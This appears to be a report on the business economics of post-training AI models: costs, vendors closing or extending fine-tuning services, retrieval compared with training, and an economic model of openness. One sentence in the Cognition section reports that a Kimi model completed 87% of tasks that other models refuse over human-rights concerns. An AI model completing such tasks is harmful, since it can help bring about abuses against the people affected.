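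Thomson Reuters's final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The two-year effort cost about $40 million in total, including roughly 30 scientists and engineers, experiments and infrastructure. The company could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. Few companies could afford such an effort, and even at Thomson Reuters the model handles only 5% to 10% of the inference in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. It mainly reviews large collections of contracts, while other models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, handle the rest.

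### The tuning that proprietary suppliers sell

OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses in 2025. In May 2026, it began to withdraw the service by closing self-service tuning to new customers (Sawers, 2026). Existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service supplied examples or a way to score answers, and OpenAI trained the model and kept the weights. By the time OpenAI announced that it was closing the service, customers had few models to choose from. One customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that supervised tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

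OpenAI also shuts down tuned models when it retires the models they were built on. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date three months in advance, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. Customers keep their examples and tests but have to find another model to train.

Microsoft gives customers more time by letting them keep running tuned OpenAI models on its Foundry service after the originals retire. In February 2026, it also extended training for existing customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But only "hundreds of customers" had used tuned versions of these popular models (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*), which is few for a company of Microsoft's size.

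Amazon sells a service, Nova Forge, that allows deeper changes by giving customers checkpoints (saved versions) of its proprietary Nova models and the machines to continue training them. Reddit says the moderation model it built with the service misses fewer threats and replaces several older models. A company can therefore customise a model extensively without open weights, but it remains dependent on Amazon.

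Falconer argues that post-training an open-weight model keeps the customisation in-house. This is true only if the company gets the trained weights, and Fireworks does not let customers export them.

### Whether a tuned model stays ahead

People who warn against specialised models usually cite BloombergGPT. Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained the 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on financial and general text and announced it in March 2023. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan found that GPT-4, released about two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement, beat it on most of the financial tasks they compared. Companies that post-train an existing model risk much less money, but a better general model can overtake theirs just as quickly.

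Cognition built SWE-1.7 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and launched it on 8 July 2026, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days later. On Cognition's own coding test, the unmodified K3 scored 58.2 and SWE-1.7 scored 54.6, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. K3 is a very large model, so SWE-1.7 may still have been better value for simpler tasks. Besides improving coding ability, Cognition wanted to make the model less likely to complete tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. K2.7 had completed 87% of a set of such tasks.

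Many companies can avoid training by using retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. When a policy changes, staff replace the document. Retrieval is probably enough for an assistant that answers questions about holiday rules. But retrieval alone passed only 11% of coding tests at C3 AI, a business-software company whose internal system for defining data does not appear in public training text. Giving leading models agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. Lorica concludes that retrieval suits information that changes, while training suits skills and knowledge that a model needs all the time.

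When a better base model appears, a company can reuse its data, tests and training software, which is the main argument against the charge that post-trained models become obsolete. C3 AI has repeated its process on five generations of models. At Thomson Reuters, the final training run cost about 1% of the total, so retraining a newer Qwen should cost far less than the first attempt, though some experiments would need repeating. Cognition could likewise train K3 on the tasks it had built for SWE-1.7.

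This reply holds only if training still improves the new base model. Airbnb's results suggest that a tuned model can lose its advantage in quality but remain faster and cheaper. Leading proprietary models with a good prompt already matched its classifier, and an even better one would not displace it unless it were also fast and cheap. A model tuned only to give better answers is more likely to be replaced when a better model comes out.

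Cursor is no longer relying on open weights for its next model. It is training a larger one from scratch with SpaceX, which bought the company, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Open weights helped Cursor build the data and skills to do this. Few other companies could follow, since Cursor is using ten times as much computing power as before, on one of the world's largest clusters.

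### How openness changes the cost of adapting a model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a company's work carries over when it changes models. Its economic model has two periods. In the first, a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, and a customer pays to adapt the developer's model. In the second, a rival developer enters and the customer chooses whether to switch. Adaptation includes training, writing prompts and setting up retrieval.

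Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, but published tools and methods also make the rival's model easier to adopt. Experience gives customers a reason to stay, because the more they use one family of models, the less it costs to adapt the next model in that family.

Suppose a company spends $100,000 adapting Qwen. With that experience, adapting the next Qwen costs $40,000. Alibaba's published tools cut the cost of adapting a rival model to $80,000, so the rival must be worth at least $40,000 more than the next Qwen to justify switching. If half of the $60,000 saving from experience also carries over to the rival, adapting it costs $50,000 and it needs to be worth only $10,000 more.

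The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

- If learning is weak, the developer opens its model fully and charges a high fee, accepting that the customer will later leave.
- If learning is stronger, it keeps the fee high but restricts openness, so that rivals are harder to adopt.
- If learning is very strong, it charges a low fee and opens more of the model, though not all of it, because experience will keep the customer.

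Requiring full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customers has less reason to charge a low fee at first, so companies may adapt models less even though each step costs less. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear when customers can take their experience with them.

The model is theoretical, with one customer and two developers. Many open-weight models carry no licence fee, so the theory fits best where developers earn money from hosting, as Alibaba does, or from commercial licences like Kimi K3's. The lesson for customers applies more widely. A company should find out how much of its work would carry over to another AI model before it becomes expert in one. Examples and automatic tests usually carry over well, but prompts written around one model's quirks don't.

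### How many companies post-train

Surveys suggest that most people who build AI software have not adopted fine-tuned models, although the research and advisory firm Forrester argues in *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen* that their moment "has finally arrived". *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that most of its 1,048 respondents had no fine-tuning in their systems. The previous year's survey by Amplify Partners, the venture capital firm where Yaron works, found that 41% fine-tuned models and 70% used retrieval. Both surveys reached mainly technical people, so fine-tuning is probably less common among ordinary businesses.

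*State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also found that fine-tuning was not widespread. Of its respondents, 57% relied on prompts and retrieval instead, according to BestHub's *What Enterprises Are Learning from the State of Agent Engineering Report*, and only 13.8% used tuned models extensively in production, according to *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025). These figures cover tuned proprietary models as well as open ones.

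Tuned models may still do a lot of work. They account for nearly all the tokens at Fireworks, and one company with Airbnb's volume can send more requests in an hour than a small business sends in a year. Xu and colleagues cite more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, but the count includes hobbyists' and researchers' experiments and omits models that companies keep private, such as Intercom's.
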